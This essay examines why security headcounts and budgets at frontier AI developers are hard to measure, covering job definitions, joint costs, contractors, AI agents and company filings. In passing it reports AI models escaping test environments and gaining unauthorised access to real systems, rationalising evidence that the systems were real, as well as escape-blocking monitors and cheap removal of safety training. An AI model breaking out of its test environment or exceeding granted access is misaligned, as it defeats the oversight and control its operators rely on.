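# Why security staffing and spending inside frontier AI companies is hard to measure

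## What is being measured and why people want to know

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across almost any subject. The group usually includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a handful of Chinese companies. All of them employ people to keep intruders away from their models and computer systems. No public source gives complete figures for how many people do this work at any of these companies, or what it costs.

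Even which companies count as frontier AI companies depends on the definition chosen. California's *SB 53* (2025), an AI transparency law, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The EU's detailed safety and security rules were drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under them, according to a statement by the drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu. With so few companies, adding or dropping one can change any industry total considerably.

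### Model weights

People worry most about the security of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and their final values determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else the company owns. A rival building an equivalent model from scratch needs chips, training data and engineering know-how. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might be able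 to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). In December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* described the investment behind the most powerful models as billions of dollars, so the saving to a thief has grown.

A thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, considers an adversary who strips the protections from stolen weights and distributes the unrestricted model widely. Removing the protections is cheap. Jeffrey Ladish said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that his group at the nonprofit Palisade Research had removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

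An intruder can do harm by tampering with a model instead of stealing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as secret interference with a system's development to influence its behaviour, and gives the example of hidden code that lets an outsider take control. The defences against theft and tampering only partly overlap. A limit on how much data can leave a computing cluster makes it hard to steal terabytes of weights, but it doesn't stop someone from altering them in place. California's law covers both dangers, since it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". RAND's study deals with theft but not tampering. Two estimates of "the cost of protecting weights" could therefore differ because only one includes tampering.

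### Security, safeguards and alignment research

Security means protecting a company's systems and models from attackers, including any who work there. It includes weight protection, which aims to prevent theft of or tampering with the model's weights, and corporate IT security, which covers laptops, email, accounts and offices, as at any other firm. Safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing a model, for example by blocking requests for malware. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend, regardless of who is using them or whether anyone is attacking.

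Public documents use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard as any protective measure intended to keep an AI system from causing harm, which covers much alignment work and some security work. A "safeguards team" at one company may do work that another company assigns to security.

Incidents are also hard to assign to one kind of work, because security, alignment and safeguards can all bear on the same one. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation was testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no internet connection, but somebody had misconfigured it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational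 security and two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do damage in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were also deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking, so that the testers could see what they were capable of. The post also states that the company's internal security posture played no part in the incidents, so it uses "security" in two senses.

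Part of Anthropic's response was a classifier, a program that watches a model during a test and blocks any attempt to escape from the test environment. The people who built it could reasonably be counted as security staff, safeguards staff or alignment researchers. Anthropic's list of security threats now also includes the risk of its own models hacking their way out of its systems. If the attacker can be a model, some security work is also alignment work, and any count that separates the two has to rely on a convention about which work belongs where.

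### Four inputs

An input measure is a count of what a company puts into security. There are four things one could count.

Staff is the most familiar input. Since many people give security only part of their time, it is usually counted in full-time equivalents, where one unit is one person working full time. Money covers salaries, software, contractors, specialised hardware and guarded buildings. AI developers also have to count computing power, which most industries can ignore. Anthropic runs automated monitors over the records of what its models did in tests, and it has unreleased models look for weaknesses in their own test environments. The chips that do this could otherwise be training models or serving customers.

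The last input is time lost to delay, including experiments that a research team did not run, which no invoice records. After OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it patched the weaknesses. At the highest levels of protection, lost time could become the largest input. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer might protect its research methods as well as its weights, and the measures it describes for the top levels include restrictions on researchers' travel and on whom they may talk to.

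These inputs can move in different directions, as they did at Anthropic in spring 2026. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy" and some researchers from training to safeguards and security, and it paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs.

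Suppose all 150 engineers worked only on security for three months. That is 150 × 3/12, or 37.5 full-time equivalents over the year, a large addition to most security teams. Yet a December headcount of the security department would not include them. The security budget might not include their pay either, because they were already on another department's payroll. The delay to new products was probably substantial, but nobody outside the company can estimate its cost. Conversely, a company that replaces human reviewers of security logs with an AI monitor reduces its staff and uses more computing power, and may well be safer as a result.

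The figure of 150 also combines security with reliability and privacy, and Anthropic gives no split. It is therefore only an upper limit on product engineers' contribution to security. Anthropic gives no number for the researchers.

### Outcomes and proxies

An outcome measure is a judgement of how well protected a company is, regardless of what it spent. The best-known scale, RAND's, runs from level 1 to level 5 according to how capable an attacker the developer can withstand. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributed this to two unnamed people and noted that Reuters could not verify it. Even if the rating is right, it does not show whether the companies spent little or spent a great deal on a very hard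 problem.

The inference is no more reliable in the other direction. Anthropic's effort in the spring was large by any input measure, but Anthropic later conceded that the work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the July incidents took place. Some valuable measures also cost little. For example, Anthropic lists among its results a reduction in the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This closes off routes for an attacker and may need few people, although it will annoy the staff who lose access.

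People measure inputs such as staffing and spending partly because outcomes are hard to observe. A company with no known thefts may have excellent defences, may not have attracted a serious attacker, or may have failed to notice a theft. Inputs can at least be counted in principle, and they change before outcomes do. A company that has just doubled its security staff will probably be better protected next year than its current rating suggests. Some decisions also require knowing the cost itself.

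Outsiders can rarely see the inputs either, so they use proxies, which are observable quantities that stand in for ones they cannot observe. For instance, they can use the number of security jobs a company advertises to estimate how many security staff it employs. Inferring staff numbers from job advertisements is uncertain, and inferring protection from staff numbers is probably even less reliable.

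### Who would use the figures

Regulators have the most direct use for figures on security staffing and spending, because they have to decide whether a company is doing enough and whether to compel it to do more. California's law lists ten topics that a large developer's published safety framework must address, including protection of unreleased weights but not staff counts or budgets. The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may follow as one way of complying with the AI Act, comes closer. It requires them to give the people who manage serious risks adequate human, financial and computational resources, according to the security professionals' association ASIS. That duty covers risk management in general, not just security, but an official who wants to check it will need numbers. The European Commission has been able to demand information from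 companies since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The cost of security also affects the case for requiring it of all companies or funding it publicly. Ladish guessed that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said the estimate was not well calibrated. If the true share is anywhere near that, companies that spend that much will fall behind competitors that do not, so few will do it voluntarily. If the share is only two or three per cent, the case is much weaker.

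Investors would use the figures to value a company. Underspending is a risk to them because theft of the model weights could destroy much of what they paid for, but adequate spending reduces future profits. ProtoThema reports that Anthropic responded to the Financial Times story by saying that countering advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment. Investors can't estimate how much more without knowing what the company spends today.

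Customers have a narrower decision to make about which developer, if any, to trust with their data. A hospital that sends patient records to a model cares mainly about the security of the systems that store those records, and less about whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the model's weights. An outcome measure, such as an independent audit of those systems, would be more useful to the hospital than any headcount.

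Philanthropic funders may need the input figures more than anyone. A foundation choosing between security work and alignment research wants to know what an extra million dollars would achieve in each, which depends on how much others already spend. Ladish argued for security on the grounds that plans for aligning powerful models rely on a careful developer, and a thief is unlikely to be careful, so a theft could waste the alignment work. He also thought that security needs no fundamental scientific breakthrough, whereas alignment may. Companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights, so a donor's money might only replace what they would have spent anyway. Ladish thought those reasons were strong enough to carry companies to level 3 of RAND's scale, perhaps level 4, but not to level 5. He is an advocate for more security work and was speaking in early 2024, when the companies were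 far smaller. But if he is right about the incentives, a funder needs to know how much of a company's security budget goes on defence against the strongest states, not the total, and that figure is harder to find.

These figures are hard to get for three reasons. Companies keep the details secret, partly for the good reason that describing their defences helps attackers. Parent companies and cloud providers do some of the security work with their own staff and budgets, so a developer's own numbers leave it out. Ordinary IT security is also hard to separate from weight protection, because an attack on the weights may well begin with an employee's email or laptop.

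## Which jobs count as security work

Anyone counting a company's security staff has to decide which jobs to include, and the companies' own labels are little help. At Anthropic, "corporate security" means protecting laptops, accounts and office software. xAI's *Supervisor, Security* (2026), an advertisement for a job in Austin, uses the term for a physical security team that deals with trespassers, protests and threats to individual employees. xAI lists the job under "People & HR, Operations", so a count based on department names could miss it.

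The nearest thing to a common standard is the NICE Framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *NICE Framework* (2025) lists 41 work roles in five categories, and *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added a role for managing risks in the supply chains of technology products. A work role is an area of responsibility, so one job can include several.

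The *NICE Framework*, as published online by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes database administration and technical support among its roles, so counting every listed role would include much of an ordinary IT department. Yet the list has no role for guarding a building or for stopping customers from misusing a product, and AI developers employ people to do both.

### Eight functions

A count at an AI developer might include the eight functions below. The match with NICE roles is approximate.

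| Function | Closest NICE work roles | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight protection | Cybersecurity Architecture, Secure Systems Development | Weights |
| Infrastructure and product security | Secure Software Development, Software Security Assessment, Vulnerability Analysis | Weights and customer data |
| Corporate IT security | Systems Administration, Technical Support | Office systems directly, weights indirectly |
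| Physical security | None | Weights (at data centres), people and equipment (at offices) |
| Insider-risk work | Insider Threat Analysis | Weights and office systems |
| Detection and response | Defensive Cybersecurity, Incident Response, Digital Forensics | Weights and office systems |
| Compliance | Security Control Assessment, Privacy Compliance | Weights and office systems, indirectly |
| Safeguards | None | Neither |

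Work that only protects model weights is easiest to see in research projects. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, described two such projects in October 2026. One prototypes how the company's main systems would work under extreme security, including separation from outside networks. The other checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which could expose some kinds of tampering.

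Infrastructure jobs are broader. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes one team that secures everything from the hardware to the storage that holds model weights and user data. One of its projects is encrypting checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Others, such as network isolation and the management of passwords and keys, also protect whatever else is on the same machines. Product security jobs focus more on customers. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) lists among the team's problems what happens when a model runs code or holds login credentials delegated to it.

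Anthropic describes corporate security as everything outside production infrastructure and calls the team "deliberately small", but the people who do this work may have other titles. Anthropic's *IT Systems Engineer* builds and maintains the systems that every employee uses, and Anthropic lists the job under the Security department. The advertisement also connects the job to AI Safety Level 4, a grade on the company's own scale of protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Security* is a full-time security job, but Anthropic lists it under Technical Program Management. A count of the Security department would include the IT engineer and leave out the security program manager.

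Physical security also covers different kinds of work. Anthropic's *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* works on security for the buildings that house the company's AI chips, while OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence and Threat Analyst* looks for physical threats to executives, employees and facilities. xAI's *Infrastructure Security Engineer, Datacenter* combines physical security with the security of chips and of the low-level software that starts a computer, so it belongs to two of the eight functions.

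Insider-risk staff look for employees or contractors who might steal or sabotage something, while detection and response staff look for intruders of any kind. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* role combines both jobs and involves working with the human resources and legal departments. Anthropic advertises for a separate insider-risk investigator to protect its people, data and infrastructure. Investigators in these jobs may start with a suspicious download and only later learn whether the employee took a customer list or part of a model.

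Compliance staff write policies and show auditors that the company follows them. Anthropic's *Security GRC Specialist* (governance, risk and compliance) belongs to the security department but also handles privacy and AI safety requirements. *Team Pillars*, a recruiting guide to Anthropic's security teams, includes Compliance and "IT & Corporate" among them, although the guide is not hosted on Anthropic's own domain.

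A strict definition of security work excludes all safeguards staff. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic was hiring enforcement analysts for subjects such as nuclear weapons, explosives and financial scams. OpenAI does part of this work in a separate department, Intelligence and Investigations, where the job in OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* is based. But its Security department also investigates misuse. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* covers both attackers who try to break into OpenAI and people who use its models to attack others. The same hacking group could be doing both, so it is sensible to have one person investigate it, but an outsider cannot tell how much of that person's time to count as security work.

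Some security staff do work that doesn't fit well into any of the eight functions. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* guards prototypes and unreleased hardware against leaks, theft and counterfeiting. The job would raise OpenAI's security headcount without necessarily making its weights safer. A security team at Google DeepMind, by contrast, may not do some of the work that security teams at other companies do. According to a reposted advertisement for a *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team*, the team leaves conventional infrastructure protection to Google so that it can concentrate on attacks specific to AI.

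### Why IT security and weight protection share costs

Some of the most ordinary security tasks protect both office systems and model weights, so sorting the work by task does not solve the problem with job titles.

An attacker can take control of an employee's laptop by sending a link that exploits an out-of-date browser, then read the employee's email and wait. When the employee next logs in to the computing cluster, the attacker can use the same connection and reach the model weights if the employee has access to them. Updating the browser in time would have protected both the email and the weights. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) is a job hardening laptops and controlling accounts, and Anthropic explains why it matters: "Everything that makes Claude what it is sits behind that environment."

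Identity management, which controls who can log in to which systems, has the same double use. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* describes engineers who build login and credential systems to protect model weights, customer data and training data. Access logs record who opened what and when, and investigators need them after a break-in whether the target was the payroll or a model.

Accountants call this kind of cost a joint cost, meaning one that serves several purposes and can't be divided between them by measurement. Suppose a company has an identity team of 20 people. If it had no weights to protect, it would still need 12 of them to run logins for its office systems. If it had weights but no office systems, it would need 15. Protecting weights therefore adds 8 people (20 − 12), and protecting office systems adds 5 (20 − 15). The company would need the remaining 7 for either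 purpose alone. It could honestly report any number from 8 to 15 as working on weight protection.

The rule a company chooses for dividing the 7 will largely determine the answer. If it divides them by number of accounts, nearly all go to office systems, because few employees need access to weights. If it divides them by the value of what they protect, nearly all probably go to the weights.

The better figure depends on why someone is asking. A funder who wants to know how much extra effort the weights require should use 8, since the company would employ the other 12 anyway. Someone estimating the cost of a secure laboratory that only holds and runs a model should use 15. For most other purposes, I expect the range to be more useful than a single number, and it at least shows that the total depends on which jobs are counted.

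### A hypothetical company of 5,000 people

These choices can change a security headcount by a factor of several. The table below shows a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, and each row adds a group to those counted in the row above.

| Who the count includes | People | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Weight protection alone | 60 | 1.2% |
| Also infrastructure and product security | 210 | 4.2% |
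| Also corporate IT and physical security | 300 | 6% |
| Also security-adjacent staff | 500 | 10% |

For simplicity, the infrastructure and product security row also includes detection and response, insider-risk work and compliance. The example excludes safeguards staff.

A critic could truthfully say that 1.2% of this company's staff work on security, while the company could truthfully say 10%. Comparisons between companies are even more likely to mislead. Suppose a rival of the same size counts only weight protection and reports 5%. It would look half as committed to security as the first company, even though it has 250 people protecting weights, more than four times as many as the first company.

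The step from 300 to 500 is the hardest for an outsider to check. Anthropic used the term "security-adjacent" when it gave its staffing expectation of 5 to 10% of employees, but has not published which jobs it covers. The term presumably includes people who support security from other departments, many of them for only part of the week.

The count also depends on how it treats people who spend only part of their time on security. Suppose the company has 400 infrastructure engineers who build and run its computing clusters and spend a tenth of their time on security. Leaving aside the 200 security-adjacent staff, a count by department includes only the 300 people in dedicated teams, or 6% of the company. A count in full-time equivalents adds 40 (400 × 0.1) for the engineers, which makes 340, or 6.8%. A count of everyone with security duties adds all 400, which makes 700, or 14%.

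Full-time equivalents are the best of these measures of effort, but they depend on knowing that staff spend a tenth of their time on security. An engineer who rewrites a login service to make it faster, and closes a security hole while doing so, could reasonably record the week as either performance or security work. If the true fraction were a twentieth or a fifth, the estimate of 40 full-time equivalents would become 20 or 80.

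Anthropic's roadmap shows the same difficulty at a real company. Anthropic writes that many of the roadmap's goals need people from many departments to coordinate across reporting lines. The main security goal is a long list of improvements, partly redacted in the public version, and the company aims to complete most of them by July 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic added data-centre physical security and platform security to the list because it was building more data centres of its own.

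Another goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees, outside attackers or the models themselves. Anthropic calls this goal "cross-cutting". The records would help with weight protection, insider-risk work and alignment.

Resources can also move between functions during a year. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its long-range security research from mid-May to the end of September, to concentrate on a list of general improvements. A count of people working on weight protection could have fallen that month even if the company was putting as much effort into security as before.

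A security team may try to move some of its work to other departments. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* job includes "expanding security ownership beyond the security team" by giving other engineers designs and tools they can use without being security experts. If this succeeds, departments that a security headcount leaves out will do more of the company's security work.

### Contractors and AI agents

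A count of employees also leaves out anyone who works for a supplier. The data-centre job at Anthropic involves managing guard companies, general contractors and integrators, the firms that install equipment such as cameras and door controls. A headcount would include the one person in this job but not the guards, who could be a much larger group. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. Ten such posts would need 42 guards, compared with the 60 people the hypothetical company employs on weight protection.

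US federal agencies have found contractors hard to count despite official guidance to keep good workforce data. GAO, the government's audit office, found that most of the 23 agencies it reviewed could not state the size and cost of their cyber workforce. Their incomplete tallies came to at least 63,934 federal employees and 4,151 contractors, costing $14.6 billion a year. The contractor figure is probably less reliable, because 22 of the 23 agencies had partial data or none on these workers, according to FedScoop's *Cyber contractor workforce details a mystery to most agencies, GAO finds*. The definition GAO used also covers people who do IT work, so even a complete tally would not have shown how many people did security work.

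AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, also make headcounts a less reliable measure of security work, because they do work that employees would otherwise do but don't appear on the payroll. Application security engineers at Anthropic use Claude to search code for flaws, write the repairs and make a first assessment of flaws that outsiders report. The engineers decide which problems matter and review the results, a role the company calls "the judgment layer."

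Counting AI agents instead doesn't help much. Aditya Soni of Reuters reported that about 30,000 were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That figure covers all kinds of research and engineering, so we can't tell from it how many agents were doing security work.

There is also no sensible way to convert automated screening into full-time equivalents. Anthropic screens every action the agents take before it happens. It screened more than a billion actions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. If a person needed ten seconds to check each action, a billion checks would take about 17,000 people working 160 hours a month. No company would have hired that many people to do this, so it would be absurd to include them in a headcount, but adding nothing would leave the screening out entirely. Computing power would be a better measure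 of this work than staff.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a system to automate red-teaming, or deliberate attack on one's own defences, and had compared it with human testers. The testers were outsiders taking part in the company's bug bounty, which rewards people who find ways past the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The comparison used 8 questions from the bounty and 3 generations of classifiers, making 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

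According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's roadmap, hundreds of people had taken part in the bounty. As outsiders, they would not have appeared in the company's headcount, so replacing them with an automated system would leave the headcount unchanged, even though almost all the labour behind the tests had changed. Anthropic's figures for how long each method took from start to finish don't measure that labour either, because they leave out the hours participants worked, the computing power the system used and the staff time needed to build it.

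Whether any of this work belongs in a security count is also doubtful. The system attacked classifiers that prevent misuse. Anthropic's May roadmap listed the project under safeguards and defined security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models, which would exclude the project. OpenAI's Security department also investigates misuse, so engineers who built such a system there might well count as security staff.

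## Company filings and what they leave out

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them about anything important. The figures in a prospectus therefore deserve more trust than those in a blog post or job advertisement. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq.

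Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a good idea of the company's size. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the filing on the blog thezvi. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year.

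Anthropic's financial figures give only a very high upper limit on its security spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports half-year revenue of $16,286 million and an operating loss of $693 million, so running the company cost about $17.0 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion spent on computing leaves about $8.0 billion for salaries, share awards, marketing, offices and other expenses. That $8.0 billion includes security salaries, guards and security software, but the computing power used to monitor Anthropic's systems is probably counted in the $8.95 billion.

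The headcount is more useful because it allows a percentage to be converted into a number of people. Anthropic expects 5 to 10% of its employees to do security or security-adjacent work, which would be 265 to 530 people out of 5,300. That range is calculated from a stated expectation, and nobody has counted the people who do this work.

Reuters saw an earlier, confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose in that draft how much it had spent on safety research, although it has published elsewhere the share of computing power that went to safety in one sample week. Safety research and security are different budgets, so a figure for safety research would not have shown how much Anthropic spent on security. Press coverage of the public version has not reported a figure for security staff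 or spending either, but this is only weak evidence that the filing contains none, since reporters who read a prospectus look for profits and losses first.

Anthropic does give figures for individual costs when they help explain its results. In an amendment on 2 November, it attributed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Security spending is probably too small to be listed separately in this way. If Anthropic had 400 security staff who each cost $1 million a year, they would cost $100 million a quarter, or 0.6% of the roughly $17.5 billion it spent in the third quarter. Doubling the team would barely change the operating result, so management would not need to mention it to investors.

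### The delayed training run

Anthropic did disclose, in the risk section of its prospectus, that security work had delayed its training of a new frontier model. It put off pre-training by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights and intellectual property, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Pre-training is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic warned investors that such delays could hold back revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

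The delay would not appear in a security budget. Anthropic pays its researchers whether or not a training run has started, and records their salaries as research. It also pays for its chips either way, and its contracts require it to pay for much of its cloud capacity however much it uses. Any lost sales would not appear in the accounts, which record only transactions that took place.

An outsider cannot work out the cost of the delay from the filing either. Anthropic wrote that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), but the company will still pay that when the run goes ahead. The cost of the delay depends on what the chips did in the meantime. Anthropic's computing bill for all purposes averaged about $1.5 billion a month in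 the first half of the year. If it had set aside a tenth of that capacity for the new model and the chips had stood idle for a month, it would have wasted about $150 million. If it used the chips to serve customers, it wasted almost nothing, and the delay might even have saved money by reducing the need for expensive short-term rentals.

The effect on sales is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, which is about 14% a month if growth was steady. If all of that growth depended on new models and every one of them came a month late, revenue would be about 12% lower, a loss of $2.0 billion in a quarter like the third. That assumption is extreme, since much of the growth must have come from models already on sale. A realistic figure could be anywhere from nothing to a large fraction of $2.0 billion, and the filing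 has no forecast to narrow the range.

Ground lost to competitors has no market price. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. A delay of that length would erase half of a three-month lead.

On 30 November, Amodei wrote about moving pre-training of the next frontier model from November to January. This may be the same delay that Anthropic disclosed in October, an extension of it, or a second one, so adding the two together could count the same weeks twice. In October Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason, but Amodei also wanted time to improve the model's alignment, so the six weeks were for both security and alignment.

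The staff involved are also hard to classify. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, about 2% of its workforce. Mathur does not break these numbers down by type of work. Anthropic is also writing its own software to replace products from outside suppliers. This removes a route for attackers, but an accountant would reasonably treat it as ordinary software development.

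Even Anthropic may not know the final cost yet. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses certain new models to help build their successors. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Rijo explains that meeting this threshold would trigger extra safety rules. Investors therefore know that further costs are likely, but not how large they will be.

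### What US securities rules require

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, lists what companies must disclose outside their financial statements in Regulation S-K. Item 101 requires a description of the business, including the number of employees and any workforce measures that management focuses on, where these are material to understanding the business. It does not require a breakdown by department, so a prospectus can give a total headcount and no figure for security.

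Cybersecurity has its own item, 106, which the SEC adopted in July 2023 for annual reports. A company must describe how it identifies and manages material risks from cyberattacks, including whether it uses outside assessors and has a process for checking its suppliers. It must state whether such risks, including those from past incidents, have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. It must also explain how the board oversees these risks, which managers are responsible for them, and what expertise those managers have.

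Item 106 does not require companies to disclose their security budget or the number of security staff. A company with 3 security employees and one with 3,000 could both comply in full, and their descriptions might look similar. The SEC originally proposed requiring more detail about companies' defences, but it cut back the requirements after commenters objected that the information would help attackers.

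The form for a first share sale does not include Item 106, so Anthropic's first Item 106 disclosure should come with its annual report for 2026, early in 2027. That report should at least identify who is responsible for security and describe how the board supervises them, but there is no reason to expect a spending figure.

Under a separate rule, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Attorney General can delay the report if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Materiality is hard to judge when model weights are stolen, because the developer keeps its own copy and can go on serving customers as before. The damage would come from future competition and misuse, so the company has to estimate how much business it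 might lose to a thief it may not have identified.

Filings can still reveal incidents. In its prospectus, Anthropic said four of its models had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. It had suspended certain cybersecurity tests as a result and paused some of the riskier training environments. NDTV describes these details as previously undisclosed. A company risks a lawsuit if it warns investors about a danger in general terms while knowing that the danger has already materialised. Leaving out the size of the security team creates much less legal risk.

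For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, a new accounting rule will require US companies to divide each main line of expenses into employee pay, depreciation and a few other categories. Anthropic's accounts for 2027 should therefore show how much of its research spending goes on pay, but they won't separate security engineers' pay from that of other engineers.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires these companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted that purpose. The directors choose the standards for measuring progress. Security spending would be a natural choice, since the company's purpose is the responsible development of AI, but the law does not require them to include it.

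### Filings by other developers

At least Anthropic's accounts are mostly about frontier AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, and Meta had about 74,000. Their annual reports for that year contain the cybersecurity descriptions that Item 106 requires, but no security budget or headcount. If Google DeepMind had 500 security staff of its own, they would make up less than 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, and a reader could not distinguish them from the people who protect Gmail or the advertising business.

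Microsoft gives more detail, dividing its roughly 228,000 employees (as of June 2025) among operations, product research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. But security staff could be in almost any of these groups. An engineer who protects a data centre might count as operations, one who writes login software as product development, and a compliance specialist as administration.

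Google DeepMind's British subsidiary must also file its own accounts, which cover the developer more directly than Alphabet's do. British law requires all but small companies to report the average number of employees in each category of staff. However, the directors choose the categories based on how they organise the business, so security would appear separately only if they chose to show it. The subsidiary's staff are also only some of the people who protect its models, because much of the infrastructure belongs to Google.

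SpaceX absorbed xAI early in 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Its accounts now combine rockets, satellites and AI. A security total for the whole company would include guards at launch sites and engineers who protect satellite links, so it would reveal little about the protection of xAI's models. OpenAI was still preparing to go public when The Indian Express reported on Anthropic's draft, so it had no prospectus to compare.

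Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong prospectuses normally break down staff by function, which makes them more promising sources than American ones. Zhipu had nearly 900 employees in mid-2025 and MiniMax had about 385 that September, and each assigned roughly three quarters of them to research and development. The functions are usually broad, such as research, sales and administration, so security staff are probably counted under one of them. The numbers would be small anyway, since if 5% of MiniMax's employees worked on security, that would be about 19 people.

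### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

The lack of a rule only partly explains why companies don't publish a security total, since they could do so voluntarily. The reason they give most often is that details help attackers. Anthropic, for instance, says it redacts its published safety roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers is strong for a list of planned improvements. If a company writes that it will remove a certain kind of access by July 2027, an attacker learns that the access exists and roughly how long it will last. But an attacker who learns only that the company spends, say, $400 million on security does not find out which laptop is out of date or which employee is careless with passwords.

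A total could still help an attacker choose a target. Perhaps 5 to 15 companies have weights worth stealing, and one whose total was far below the others' would look like the easiest to attack. A sudden fall could also reveal a period of weakness, for example after layoffs. A company could reduce both risks by publishing its total once a year, some months late, in broad bands such as "$200 million to $400 million". The most capable states are unlikely to rely on such a figure, since they can test the defences directly.

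Anthropic does not seem to regard every security number as dangerous to disclose. Amodei announced in November that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He also described its new, highly restricted computing clusters. An attacker could learn at least as much from these facts as from a budget.

Large banks are the best test of the argument because criminals attack them constantly, yet some have published totals for security spending or staffing. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders in April 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees working on it in some way. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in 2021 that his bank spent more than $1 billion a year. These figures are several years old, and today's are probably higher.

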